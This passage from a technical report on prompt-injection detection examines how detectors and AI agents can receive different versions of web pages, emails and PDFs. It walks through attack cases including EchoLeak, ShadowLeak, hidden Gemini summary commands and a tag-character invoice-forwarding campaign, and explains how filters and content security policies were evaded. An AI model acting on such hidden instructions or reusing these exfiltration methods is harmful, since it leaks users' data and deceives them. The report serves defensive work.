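Zhang and colleagues also tested a detector and an agent that received the same text. BrowseSafe-Guard scanned each Markdown page before an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite read it, and software replaced any flagged page with a notice. The attacker started with the original injection and rewrote it after each failure, making up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks.

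| Result | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeded | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Succeeded within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Succeeded within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Agent completed the task on a clean page | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections, but the attacker usually found new wording that passed. Of the 862 eventual successes, 848 were on pages that the detector had scanned and judged clean. These are classifier failures by the same-input test. In the other 14, the attacker succeeded even though the detector blocked the page, in some cases because the goal was to disrupt the task.

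After each failure, the attacker received an account of what the agent had done and which parts of the goal remained unmet, and it could try again on a fresh copy of the same task. A real attacker might not get this help, so the success rate with eight attempts may be closer to what someone probing a live product could achieve. That rate is still 44 times the success rate of the original injections.

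Without a detector, newer and larger models resisted attacks better than older and smaller ones, though not nearly as well as one might expect from the developers' figures. With up to 64 attempts, the attacker succeeded on 30.66% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and 65.23% against GPT-5.5. When the goal required changing something, such as a file or a message, the rates were 7.90% and 28.52%.

### WAInjectBench and WebAgentGuard

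WAInjectBench is smaller than BrowseSafe++ and tests text and images separately. It gives a text detector only the malicious passage, so the detector doesn't have to find it in the full page. The results still show why an agent with several channels may need more than one detector. The best text detector flagged 61% of the WASP posts, while GPT-4o flagged 93% of the screenshots that contained them, but text was the better input for EIA's explicit instructions.

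Liu and colleagues also combined the detectors within each medium, treating an input as flagged if any detector flagged it. For images, this raised average recall from 38% for the best single detector to 50%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 0.2% to 14%. For text, the combined detectors wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless comments and issues. Pages in that set had an average of 6.7 comments and issues, so about 15% of harmless pages would trigger an alarm if the errors were independent.

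Another option is a single detector that reads text and pixels together. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained one in *WebAgentGuard*. It receives the same screenshot and processed HTML as the agent, along with the user's request, and runs while the agent chooses its next action. If it flags a problem, the software asks the user for permission before carrying out the action. The larger version took 3.24 seconds per page, compared with 5.43 to 7.74 for the agents, so it should rarely slow them down.

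The larger version flagged 88% of the attacks in VPI-Bench and 94% of those from EIA. In a test with pop-ups on popular websites, its recall was 90% and its false-positive rate about 8%. It also cut the success rate of VPI-Bench attacks on an agent using Gemini 2.0 Pro to zero, from between 84% and 97% depending on the site.

A detector that receives the same observation as the agent avoids most causes of a blind spot, but this detector's training data had a gap. Chen and colleagues removed style rules, scripts and tag attributes from the HTML because, they say, web agents do not perceive them directly. However, agents that read the accessibility tree do receive some tag attributes, such as alt text and ARIA labels. The attacked training pages also showed the injected instruction in the screenshot. The training data therefore included few instructions that appear only in the text, even though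 the detector can receive them.

### Pages that change after the scan

The channels described so far involve one fixed page. But a script can add text seconds after a page loads, and a person can edit the page at any time. The detector does not scan anything added after it copies the page and before the agent does.

Unit 42 documented one such case, the delayed script in the glasses advertisement. Slower changes are also common. When Khodayari and colleagues reopened pages from an archive about three months old, 34% of the injections in HTML elements were gone. They checked only for injections that had disappeared, but a page could just as easily gain one between visits. A stored verdict that a page is clean may therefore be wrong by the next visit.

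WebAgentGuard avoids this kind of blind spot by giving the detector and the agent the same copy of the page. The page can still change before the agent acts, because the agents in that test took at least five seconds to choose an action. *Building Browser Agents* describes agents that miss their target when a layout changes quickly. In that case the detector has scanned everything the agent read, but the agent may click on something that wasn't in their copy.

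### Pages made for agents

A server can also send different pages to different visitors at the same moment. It can tell visitors apart by their request headers, their network address, or signs that software is controlling the browser. An attacker could use these differences to send an injection only to agents. A detector that fetched the page separately and looked like an ordinary browser would receive the clean version, as would a person who checked the URL afterwards.

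Even without deception by the site, this mismatch occurs when a user is logged in. In the Comet demonstration, the assistant read a code in the user's Gmail account. A detector that requested the same address from another machine would have received a login page, so it could not have scanned the user's emails for injections.

Pages made for agents are hard to count from outside. The survey by Khodayari and colleagues could not include them. Zhang and colleagues started from pages that a working agent had received, so their collection may include some. But their annotations do not record whether a person visiting the same address would have received the same page, and the rewriting removed the real web addresses needed to check this.

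## Email assistants: message parts, summaries and links

An email assistant reads a person's messages to summarise them, draft replies or carry out tasks. Anyone who knows the person's address can send text for the assistant to read. Before the assistant reads a message, other programs have usually parsed it, including the receiving mail server, a spam filter and a virus scanner.

Email originally carried only plain text in basic Latin characters. In 1992, an extension called MIME let one message hold several parts of different types, and in 1995 Netscape introduced HTML email, according to *Re: What's Up Johnny?* (2019), a paper on attacks against encrypted email. As of 2019, no standard defined which HTML elements a mail program should support.

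| Part of the email | What it holds | How two programs can end up with different text |
|---|---|---|
| Headers | Sender, recipient, subject, date, and the type and encoding of the body | An assistant may receive only a few of them |
| Plain-text part | The message without formatting | Most mail programs display the HTML part instead |
| HTML part | The message with formatting | CSS can hide text that an extractor keeps |
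| Quoted replies | Earlier messages, copied into the body | Some software trims them, and a sender can invent them |
| Attachments | Files, including complete emails | A scanner may not open every layer |

IRONSCALES's *The Attachment Inside the Attachment* describes an example of the last row, a phishing email from April 2026 whose main payload was in a second email attached to the first. IRONSCALES, which sells email security, says that many mail gateways do not fully open such attachments. An assistant that did open them would read text that the gateway had not scanned.

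### One message with two bodies

*Email Smuggling with Differential Fuzzing of MIME Parsers*, by Andarzian, Meyers and Poll, describes a common message type that carries a plain-text version and an HTML version of the same email. The recipient's mail program chooses which to display. The two versions are supposed to match, but the sender's software writes both, and the format does not enforce this.

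Suppose the HTML part of a supplier's email reads "The delivery has moved to Thursday". The plain-text part has the same sentence, followed by an instruction for any AI assistant to mark the supplier as trusted. A person whose mail program displays HTML sees only the first sentence.

| Mail filter scans | Assistant reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HTML part | HTML part | The instruction reaches neither |
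| HTML part | Plain-text part | Blind spot |
| Plain-text part | HTML part | Surplus text, and perhaps a false alarm |
| Plain-text part | Plain-text part | Hidden from the person only |
| Both parts | Plain-text part | The filter receives the instruction, along with some surplus text |

The blind spot in the second row could easily arise by accident. It makes sense for a filter designed to protect people to scan the part that people see, while an assistant's developer may prefer the plain-text part because it needs no conversion and uses fewer tokens. Flagging every email whose parts differ would be impractical because the plain-text part of a newsletter may contain little more than "view this email in your browser".

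At least one real phishing email has included a prompt in its plain-text part. The blog post *promptbait* (2025) describes a fake password-expiry notice sent to a Gmail user. The prompt seemed designed to send an AI security tool into long chains of reasoning so that it would not label the email as phishing. If so, the sender wanted the filter to read the part that the person did not, the opposite of the blind spot above. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection in Email Phishing* appears to cover the same campaign, and quotes the researcher as unable to say "with absolute certainty" that prompt injection was the aim. The text could also have been noise or a false flag.

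### Mail filters that misread the structure

A filter can also miss text because it misreads where a part begins or how the sender encoded it. Andarzian and colleagues looked for such errors by generating thousands of unusual messages and giving them to four open-source programs: the mail server Postfix, the spam filter SpamAssassin, the virus scanner ClamAV and the mail program Evolution. Their two message generators produced 448 and 349 distinct cases in which at least one of the other programs read a message differently from Evolution. They traced these cases to 15 causes, but they inspected only about half of the cases in the largest groups and may have missed other causes.

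They then tested whether the differences mattered in a complete mail system. They wrote emails containing a standard test string that SpamAssassin should always mark as spam, and combined the string with each cause in turn. With three of the causes, the string got past the filter and appeared on the screen.

| Fault in the message | What SpamAssassin did | What the mail program did |
|---|---|---|
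| Two headers that give different encodings | Followed the second, and so scanned undecoded text | Followed the first, and displayed the decoded text |
| Two headers that give different message types | Followed the second, and missed text placed before the first part | Followed the first, and displayed that text |
| An extra colon in the encoding header | Ignored the header, and so scanned undecoded text | Evolution decoded the text; a second mail program, Thunderbird, did not |

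None of the tests got a virus test file past ClamAV, although three causes went untested because the necessary changes would have spoiled the file. ClamAV tries to decode base64 text regardless of the headers, which probably protected it from the first fault. It misses less because it scans more than a strict reading of the message would require.

Commercial services have similar problems. The talk *Inbox Invasion* (Black Hat Asia, 2025) covered 16 attachment detectors, including those of Gmail and iCloud, and seven mail programs. The researchers found 19 new ways to evade detection, and every service they tested was affected.

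Neither study tested an AI assistant, so neither shows that a malformed email can get an injection past a filter and into a model. The result would depend on which software parses the message for the assistant. If a mail program supplies the text, any difference between how the filter and that program parse the message would affect the assistant too. If the assistant uses its own parser, some known evasions would probably fail and new ones might appear. The choice of mail program could also matter, since Thunderbird and Evolution differed on four of the 15 causes.

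*Defensive Handling of MIME Parsing Ambiguities in Email Delivery* (Chen, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, proposes that a scanner cover at least every attachment that a supported mail program could plausibly expose. The draft defines the receiving side as mail programs and webmail, so an operator who wanted the same coverage for an assistant would have to add the assistant's parser to the set of supported programs.

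### Hidden text meant for the filter

Most hidden text in malicious email appears to target the filter rather than the recipient's assistant. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, described two scams from spring 2026. One contained text copied from a genuine Adidas newsletter in a zero-size font. The other contained part of a romance novel in pale blue on a slightly different pale blue, with a contrast ratio of about 1.03. Neither passage contained instructions. The senders apparently hoped that an AI filter would read the innocent text and judge the whole message harmless.

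Sublime's filter caught both. Wescott told IT Brew that the company had seen a few dozen distinct cases in one week but had not seen the tactic work. Older filters may be easier to fool. *Email cloaking*, a 2025 paper, reports a test in which researchers used 16 CSS properties to add invisible text to spam samples, then sent 2,240 messages to accounts at 14 email providers. Some of the spam reached the inbox at 12 of them.

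Attackers can also use invisible Unicode both to hide prompts and to evade filters. Microsoft (2026) searched email for tag characters, which are invisible copies of ordinary letters, to find hidden prompts. Its first search rule also matched the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain tag characters. The corrected rule mostly found finance-themed phishing that used the characters to get past filters, and these matches rose sharply on 9 February 2026.

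Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls an attack on a mailbox assistant "direct" and an attack on a filter's verdict "indirect", but both are indirect by the usual definition. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that attempts to get a harmless verdict made up almost all the prompt injection Sublime saw in real email.

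### The invoice emails of October 2026

On 22 October 2026, Sublime observed a campaign aimed at assistants, and it published its account four days later. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the findings in detail. The emails went mostly to financial controllers and appeared to come from the target's own founders or chief executive. They carried invoices for about $88,000 from an impersonated cybersecurity company and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. Fake earlier messages below the text made each email look like part of a continuing conversation.

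The HTML also contained an element with white text, a one-pixel font, and zero width and height. Its text was written in tag characters and decoded to an instruction for an assistant to forward the email, with its PDF unchanged, to an address that looked like an accounts-payable mailbox at the target company.

Because the address was inside the company, a control that checks for data leaving the organisation might not have flagged the forwarded copy. The copy would also have come from a colleague's account, which could have made the invoice more convincing to whoever processed it.

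Tag characters are already invisible, so the sender did not need the CSS to hide the instruction from people. The two layers do affect which software receives it:

| Software that reads the message | Does it receive the instruction? |
|---|---|
| Scanner of the raw HTML | Yes, in encoded form |
| Extractor that ignores CSS and keeps all characters | Yes, in encoded form |
| Extractor that removes invisible characters | No |
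| Agent that uses webmail through the accessibility tree | No, because the element was marked `aria-hidden` |
| Agent that works from screenshots | No |

The table applies general rules for web pages and Unicode, so individual mail products may behave differently. It suggests that the instruction could reach assistants that read the message source or extracted text, but not most agents that operate webmail in a browser.

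Sublime's detector flagged the campaign. Its signals included the hidden instruction, the tag characters, the financial request, the first-time sender and the invented thread. The last three would have remained even if a parser had discarded the hidden text.

Much less is known about the effect on assistants. When Sublime tried the email on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting the message. Trent gives no model names or success rates, and reports no case in which a company's assistant forwarded an invoice. A model that never mentioned the text may have ignored it, or other software may have removed it before the model read the email. In Graves's experiments, models seldom followed instructions in invisible Unicode without being told how to decode it, which suggests that the attack would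 usually fail. The emails did not target one product, so there was also no single flaw to fix.

### False warnings in Gemini's summaries

In July 2025, Marco Figueroa of 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, disclosed a way to alter the summaries that Google's Gemini writes for Gmail users. According to IT Brew, a command in a zero-size font made the "summarize this email" feature produce a false security alert. In the demonstration, the summary warned that the user's password was compromised and gave a phone number to call.

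A person who opened the email saw an ordinary message. Gemini evidently received the hidden command as well, because the warning in its summary did not come from the visible text. The attack needed no tools and no link in the email. It relied on the user trusting a warning that seemed to come from Google more than they would trust one in a stranger's message.

Google responded that it was strengthening Gemini's defences and had seen no evidence of attackers using this method against users. It did not publish the text that Gemini receives from an email or the text that its injection classifiers scan. Outsiders can therefore tell that Gemini read different text from what the user saw, but not whether a classifier misjudged the command or never received it.

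Hidden text could still alter email summaries in 2026. ReversingLabs reports that the research group X-Labs demonstrated this. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs a project on generative AI security, called the demonstration "simple and reproducible" and said the problem dates back almost to the start of security work on language-model applications.

### EchoLeak and the link that the filter missed

The security firm Aim Security discovered EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email and company documents. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper on the case, calls it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system. The user did not have to open the attacker's email or click anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email.

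According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The leak was a controlled demonstration, and Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. Mimecast's statement that one email "silently drained data" from a Copilot inbox in June 2025 could be taken to mean a real theft.

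The attack had to pass an input check and an output check, and it used quite different methods to get past each.

Microsoft used a classifier to detect injections in retrieved content. It missed Aim Security's email, which was phrased as though its instructions were for the human recipient and did not mention AI or Copilot. Like other paraphrases, this was probably not a parsing mismatch. Microsoft has not published the classifier's exact input, but nothing in the attack depended on the classifier and the model receiving different words.

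Copilot wrote a Markdown answer with private data inside a web address. A filter was supposed to remove links to outside sites, but it recognised ordinary Markdown links and not reference-style ones, which put the address on a separate line. The program that displayed the answer recognised both kinds.

The filter and the display program had the same characters and found different links in them. If $A$ is the model's answer, $F(A)$ the links that the filter finds and $C(A)$ the links that the client (the program displaying the answer) finds, the filter misses

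$$C(A) \setminus F(A)$$

This mismatch has the same form as a blind spot, but it is in the model's output. An injection detector that scanned the incoming email perfectly would not fix it, and neither would a more capable output filter that still parsed links by the wrong rules.

Aim Security used the same reference style for an image, which a browser loads automatically, whereas a user would have had to click an ordinary link. The request for the image carried the data. A content security policy limited the sites from which the browser could load images, but the researchers got around it by sending the request through a Microsoft service that the policy allowed.

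*Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (2026) describes a similar weakness in another email assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, an injection in one message made the assistant submit content from dozens of others to the attacker's Google Form. Superhuman's policy allowed images from docs.google.com, and a form on that domain stores data sent in a web address, so the attack worked without any program misreading the address. Superhuman has since fixed the flaw.

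Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Microsoft did not say in its public advisory which of the steps it changed. The account of the filter and the client comes from Aim Security's tests of how Copilot behaved, not from Microsoft's code.

Copilot had leaked data through links before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw found in February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link as invisible characters. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link, which looked harmless. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a related leak in its assistant Amazon Q for Business by no longer rendering links. In the notation above, that leaves $C(A)$ empty, so the filter no longer has to identify links the same way the client does.

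### ShadowLeak and an agent on the provider's servers

EchoLeak sent data out through the user's browser. ShadowLeak, which the security company Radware disclosed in 2025, did not need the browser. It targeted Deep Research, an agent in ChatGPT that runs on OpenAI's servers and can search the web and a Gmail account the user has connected.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* describes an attack that began with an email containing visually hidden instructions. When the user asked Deep Research to work through the inbox, the agent read the instructions, looked for sensitive data in other messages, and visited the attacker's web address with that data added to it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no record of it. A filter on links in the displayed answer would have had nothing to remove.

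The agent acted on the hidden text, so it must have received it, but a person looking at the same email would not have seen it. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI ran a detector on the email or, if it did, which version of the email the detector scanned. Radware's demonstration therefore shows a difference between what a person sees and what the model receives, as in the Gemini case, but not whether a detector scanned different text from what the model received.

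OpenAI received the report in June 2025, fixed the flaw in early August and acknowledged it as resolved in September. The disclosure is not evidence that real users were attacked. The public account does not specify whether the fix changed what the agent reads, how it treats instructions in email, or which web addresses it may visit.

The mail gateway was the last point in this chain where an employer's own software could have scanned the attack. The gateway receives the complete message but not the text that the Gmail connection passes to the agent, so it would have to scan every part of the email that the agent might read. It would also have to keep doing so correctly if OpenAI or Google changed how the connection converts messages.

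## Giving the detector and the model the same input

The mail gateway in the ShadowLeak case could only guess what OpenAI's agent would read. An operator who runs the software between a file and a model doesn't have to guess. The software can convert the file once, have a detector scan the result, and pass that same result to the model:

```
file = fetch(address)
view = convert(file)          # text, page images or both

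if detector(view) == "injection":
    view = "The software blocked this content."

answer = model(instructions, request, view)
```

For any content that passes the check, $S(D)$ and $M(D)$ are the same object, so there is no blind spot or surplus text. This holds even if the converter is poor. If it drops a footer, neither the detector nor the model receives the footer, and if it returns white text, both receive it. A bad converter can still mislead the model, for example by mixing up two columns, but it can't give the model words that the detector didn't receive.

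Some systems look similar but convert the file twice:

```
if detector(extract_text(file)) == "clean":
    answer = model(instructions, request, file)
```

When an application scans a file and then sends that file to the model provider, the developer's extractor produces the text for the detector, and the provider's software produces a separate version for the model. The mismatch is easy to overlook because both versions come from the same file.

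In the safe version, `convert` has to include every step that changes the content, such as decoding, removing invisible characters and trimming. The software can enforce this by computing a fingerprint of the view it scanned and refusing to send the model anything whose fingerprint differs. This guarantee covers only what the detector receives, so a detector that truncates long inputs, or whose tokenizer deletes tag characters, can still lose text afterwards.

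Scanning doesn't have to delay an agent much. Zhang and colleagues run their classifier while the agent plans its next step, and *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the same arrangement for Google's browser agent. In this arrangement, the model reads the page before the detector finishes, so the software has to hold back the agent's actions until the result is in. Zhang and colleagues' classifier took less than a second, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36 seconds to do the same job.

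When the classifier flags a page, the software replaces the tool's result with a notice that explains the block but omits the details of the attack. An agent that received only an error might treat it as temporary and try the page again.

### How systems lose the shared input

The simplest way for the detector and the model to get different input is for a file to be downloaded twice. According to OpenAI's *File inputs* and Anthropic's *PDF support*, a developer can send either company's API the address of a PDF instead of the file. If the developer's software has already downloaded and scanned the PDF, the provider downloads it again, and the server may return something different. Developers can avoid this by sending the scanned file itself, which both APIs also accept.

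A later conversion can change the content too. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, uses the chosen model's own PDF processing if there is any and otherwise runs OCR. It forwards at most eight of the images that OCR extracts, or none if the model doesn't accept images. A developer who changes only the model's name may therefore change what the model reads.

Liu and Ming note that systems that search a collection of documents may split or merge passages after extraction, then retrieve only some of the pieces. To receive the same input as the model, the detector has to scan the retrieved pieces as they will appear in the prompt.

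An agent can also bring in new content by itself, for example by using a tool to open the attachment to an email that has already been scanned. Zhang and colleagues have developers mark every tool that could return untrusted content, including tools that read web pages, emails, calendars and uploaded files. The classifier runs each time the agent uses a marked tool. Tools that only compute generally stay unmarked. However, some models in Graves's experiments used Python to decode invisible text, and an unmarked Python tool could return the decoded instruction to the model without a scan.

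Processing by the provider is harder to control because the developer may not know about it. Alabdullah (2025) sent Azure OpenAI a PDF of about 20 pages and received an error about too many images, despite sending none. The service had evidently converted the pages to images or extracted images from them. A moderator on Microsoft's support forum replied that a 160-page PDF containing only text had worked, so the service may process different kinds of PDF differently.

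When given a spreadsheet, OpenAI's API reads up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a summary written by a model. A detector that scans the original spreadsheet may scan rows that the main model never reads, and it doesn't scan the summary, which text in a cell could have influenced.

Documented defaults can also change between models. For page images in PDFs, OpenAI's API uses low detail with older models and high detail with GPT-5.6 and later, so switching from an older model to one of these changes the image the model receives.

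A developer can avoid most of these mismatches by converting the file locally and sending the result as plain text. OpenAI recommends this for files other than PDFs because its Chat Completions interface doesn't accept them, but the conversion also gives the developer an exact copy of the text to scan.

### Choosing which version to share

The pipeline works with any kind of content, but the kind chosen affects what an attacker can hide from people, what the model can use, and how much the system costs to run.

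| Shared input | What the detector can catch | What both lose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All extractable text | Visible and hidden instructions, if the extractor returns them | Words in pictures, colour and position | False alarms on harmless hidden text |
| Only text judged visible | Visible instructions, and hidden ones that the filter leaves in | Alt text, hidden markers, searchable text behind scans | Software to judge visibility, and its mistakes |
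| Only an image of the page | Instructions a person can see, and some too faint to notice | Alt text, link addresses, exact text for copying and searching | Image processing, and often a weaker detector |

Giving the detector and the model all extractable text is the most cautious choice for text, but the model still reads things the user can't see, and the detector still has to scan harmless hidden text. Zhang and colleagues tested more than 20 models on pages with different numbers of harmless lookalikes, such as comments, hidden form fields and text for screen readers. Average balanced accuracy (the mean of recall and the share of harmless pages passed) was 90.2% with no lookalikes and 81.2% with three. Adding more made little difference. Ordinary web pages contain plenty of such markup, so the lower figure is probably more realistic.

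Giving the detector and the model the same extracted text also fails when a scanned PDF has no text layer. The extractor returns nothing, so the model can't complete its task.

Removing hidden text can remove an attack before it reaches the detector or the model. In the GitHub replay, no attack succeeded after the researchers removed the comments. But a filter has to recognize which text is hidden. OpenDataLoader's filter removed 3 of Liu and Ming's 11 kinds of hidden PDF text: tiny text, text with zero height, and text on a switched-off layer. It left the other eight, including white and transparent text. It also could not fix mismatches that don't involve hidden text, such as a font whose translation table returns the wrong letters.

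Filtering errors are less serious when the detector and the model receive the same filtered text than when the software filters only the detector's copy. If the filter misses some white text, the detector still scans it. If the filter removes something visible by mistake, the model loses that information, but the attacker still can't get text to the model without the detector scanning it.

The larger problem is that some hidden text is useful. An assistant that describes a page to a blind user needs the alt text, and agents on GitHub use hidden comments to claim tasks. Many scanned documents also have an invisible text layer, which OCR software places over the page image so that people can search the file. This layer typically uses the same drawing mode as one of Liu and Ming's hiding methods. A filter that removes all text in that mode would leave only the page image of a scanned contract,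 and a text-only model would receive an empty document.

Page images avoid that problem and remove the text layer that all 25 PDF gaps depend on. Liu and Ming consider rendering the strongest defence against those gaps if the system always uses it. Rendering gives no protection against instructions that a person can see, and little against faint ones that a model can read. The detector also needs the image at the size the model will receive. Google's *Document understanding* explains that the Gemini API shrinks large pages to fit within 3,072 × 3,072 pixels, which makes the resizing mismatch described earlier possible.

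Page images do not necessarily use more tokens than text. Google's *Media resolution* gives a default of 560 tokens per PDF page for Gemini 3 and 4, or 56,000 for a 100-page contract. Anthropic estimates that the text of a page takes 1,500 to 3,000 tokens, so the text of the same contract would use 150,000 to 300,000. This comparison is rough because companies count tokens differently and small print may need a higher resolution.

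Liu and Ming's baseline of rendering every page and running OCR took more than 20 seconds per PDF on academic papers. At that rate, 10,000 PDFs would take about 56 hours on one machine. A detector that reads images directly could skip the OCR, but several models in BrowseSafe++ detected far fewer injections in screenshots than in text.

When a developer uploads a PDF, the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google APIs all extract the text and give it to the model with the page images. OpenAI's detail setting changes only the images, so the model still gets the text even at the highest setting. To give the model only images, a developer has to render the pages locally and upload them as images.

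### Gemini 3 and the 120-page file

Gemini 3's web chat exposed none of the 25 gaps in one-page PDFs. Liu and Ming then repeated the test with PDFs of three greater lengths, adding harmless pages before the page with the gap.

| Pages in the file | Replaced meanings | Hidden text | Reading order | Font decoding | Total exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 25 |
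| 40 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 25 |
| 80 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 25 |
| 120 | 3 of 3 | 11 of 11 | 1 of 3 | 6 of 8 | 21 of 25 |

The web chat probably switched from page images to extracted text somewhere between 80 and 120 pages. Liu and Ming suggest that Google did this to save money, since the cost of processing images rises with every page. They inferred the switch from the chat's answers, without access to Google's software.

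Alternatively, the model may have received both text and images for files of every length, and relied on the images when the file was short. That seems less likely, because Google's documentation describes an API that supplies both, and that API exposed 12 gaps in one-page files.

The web chat didn't show users that anything had changed. Anyone who tested it with short PDFs would have concluded that hidden text couldn't reach the model, and might reasonably have chosen a detector that scanned only page images. An attacker could then have gotten hidden text past that detector and into the model by adding enough harmless pages. Google may have changed or removed the threshold since the test, but users have no documented limit to rely on.

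Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude* states that, in its own app, Claude processes both text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages. Claude receives the extracted text at either length, so short files don't have the protection that Gemini's web chat seemed to give them. In Howard's quiz test, Claude probably compared the text with an image, but it could not do this with longer files because it would not receive the images that might reveal a discrepancy.

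### What developers say they scan

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) says that classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files and filter out harmful content before Gemini answers. A Google help page adds that Gemini may use only part of a user's content, or none of it, and may warn the user. The 2025 post also describes a filter that stops Gemini's answers from loading external images, which EchoLeak used to send data out.

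Google was still rolling out the classifiers when it published that post in June 2025, which is another possible reason why Figueroa's hidden command worked in Gmail a month later. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google has since updated its rules, classifiers and model prompts as it finds new attacks. Google tests Gmail, Docs and other products with and without each change, but Gavish does not report the results.

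Parker writes that Chrome's agent checks every page it sees for injections. Chrome's design also withholds embedded frames, such as advertisements, from the model if they come from sites unrelated to the task, although the first version used a simpler rule. None of these documents specifies whether the classifiers receive HTML, extracted text or a picture. If Chrome's classifier scans the whole page but the model doesn't receive some of the frames, an injection in a withheld advertisement could cause a false alarm.

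Microsoft (2025) describes its general detector, Prompt Shields, as filtering malicious instructions out of documents, web pages and emails. Microsoft also lists Spotlighting, a way of separating untrusted text from instructions, and fixed rules that block known methods of leaking data.

Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026) announced an email detector in Defender for Office 365, on by default from early July 2026 for customers on certain plans. It quarantines messages that it classifies as injections with high confidence. O365Reports, an independent site, reports that Defender scans the subject and body, including HTML styling and hidden or off-screen text. A mail gateway needs this broad coverage, but it doesn't establish that Defender scans the same text that Copilot later reads. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) notes that Microsoft Search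 indexes hidden text in emails and attachments. Building that index involves a conversion separate from Defender's scan.

Microsoft also lets administrators restrict Copilot's use of email from outside the organisation. This restriction is off by default, probably because an assistant that can't read customers' emails is much less useful.

The classifier that Zhang and colleagues developed with Perplexity in 2025 scans raw content and skips model-written summaries. If the agent still receives a summary, it reads text that the classifier did not scan. This could matter if the summarising model decoded an instruction that was unreadable in the original. The classifier also does not cover images.

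| Developer | What it says it scans | What it says it gives the model | Not specified in these documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Emails, files and every page the Chrome agent sees | API: text and images from PDFs, plain text from other files | The form of the content that the classifiers scan |
| Microsoft | Documents, web pages and emails | Copilot's cloud coding agent: user input without HTML comments | Whether Defender and Copilot receive the same text from an email |
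| OpenAI | The file documentation does not mention injection scanning | API: text and images from PDFs, text from most other files | Whether a detector scans the extracted text and page images |
| Anthropic | Claude for Chrome: all untrusted content entering the context | API: text and images from PDFs | Whether the same scan covers files sent through the API |
| Perplexity | Raw output of tools that may return untrusted content | Tool output, which may include model-written summaries | Whether the agent and classifier receive identical content |

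Anthropic's statement about Claude for Chrome comes closest to describing a shared input, but it doesn't specify whether the classifiers and the model receive the content in the same form. OpenAI's file documentation covers only how the API processes files, so OpenAI may scan content elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues cite a GPT-5 system card that describes training the model to ignore injections in web pages and cutting off live connections after tool calls to limit leaks.

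Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a detector could help attackers. But a developer could confirm that the detector and the model receive the same bytes without revealing how the detector judges them.

### Mistakes that remain with a shared input

A detector that receives the same input as the model can still misjudge that input. Zhang and colleagues gave each model in their 2025 test the full HTML of every page. GPT-5 flagged 79% to 82% of the injections, depending on its settings. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged up to 87%, but about a quarter of its flags were wrong. Newer models do better, but BrowseSafe++ shows that they still miss attacks and raise false alarms.

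Wording accounts for some of these errors. Average balanced accuracy was 84.9% for injections that openly gave orders and 74.6% for those disguised as ordinary content, such as a customer service update. Both kinds were in the detector's input, so a better converter would not have helped.

Giving the detector and the model the same plain text also removes the evidence that someone hid an instruction. The models in the 2025 test were better at finding injections in comments, hidden form fields and data attributes than in visible paragraphs, tables and footers. The markup may have helped them, but so may the wording, because the researchers inserted the hidden attacks as fixed text and used a language model to blend the visible ones into the page.

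Another result suggests that an injection's placement affects detection. When Zhang and colleagues tested their detector on placements left out of its training data, its F1 fell from 0.905 to 0.788. Leaving out whole types of attack lowered it only to 0.863. A developer who changes the shared input from HTML to plain text should therefore retest the detector, even if the plain text keeps every word.

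The converter can preserve some evidence by labelling hidden text as it extracts it. For example, it might note that white text was invisible on the page. The software could include these notes in the shared view or give them only to the detector. If only the detector gets them, the two inputs are no longer identical, but there is still no blind spot because the detector receives everything the model does.

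Giving the notes to the model as well might make it more cautious, as HTML markup seemed to do in tests by Khodayari and colleagues. The software would have to stop attackers from writing fake notes, such as one that labels their text as visible and approved.

Labels work only if the converter detects that text was hidden, and some PDF tricks leave little sign of this in the extracted text. Tools that compare the extracted text with the displayed page can catch some of these tricks. Neither method helps with an instruction that is plainly visible and reads like part of the document. Even a correct verdict protects the user only if software acts on it, because models often follow injections that they can identify when asked.

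## Comparing the displayed page with the extracted text

A detector that scans exactly what the model reads still can't identify sentences that were invisible on the page, because extraction usually discards that evidence. Another remedy is to display the original file and compare the page with the extracted text. If a sentence is in the text but not on the page, the software treats it as suspicious.

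Software can find differences between the displayed page and the extracted text by rendering the page, running OCR on the image, and comparing the two texts. This is slow, but it works however the attacker hid the text. Searching the file's code or a browser's style settings for known ways of hiding text is faster, but it misses any method its rules don't cover.

### How PhantomLint works

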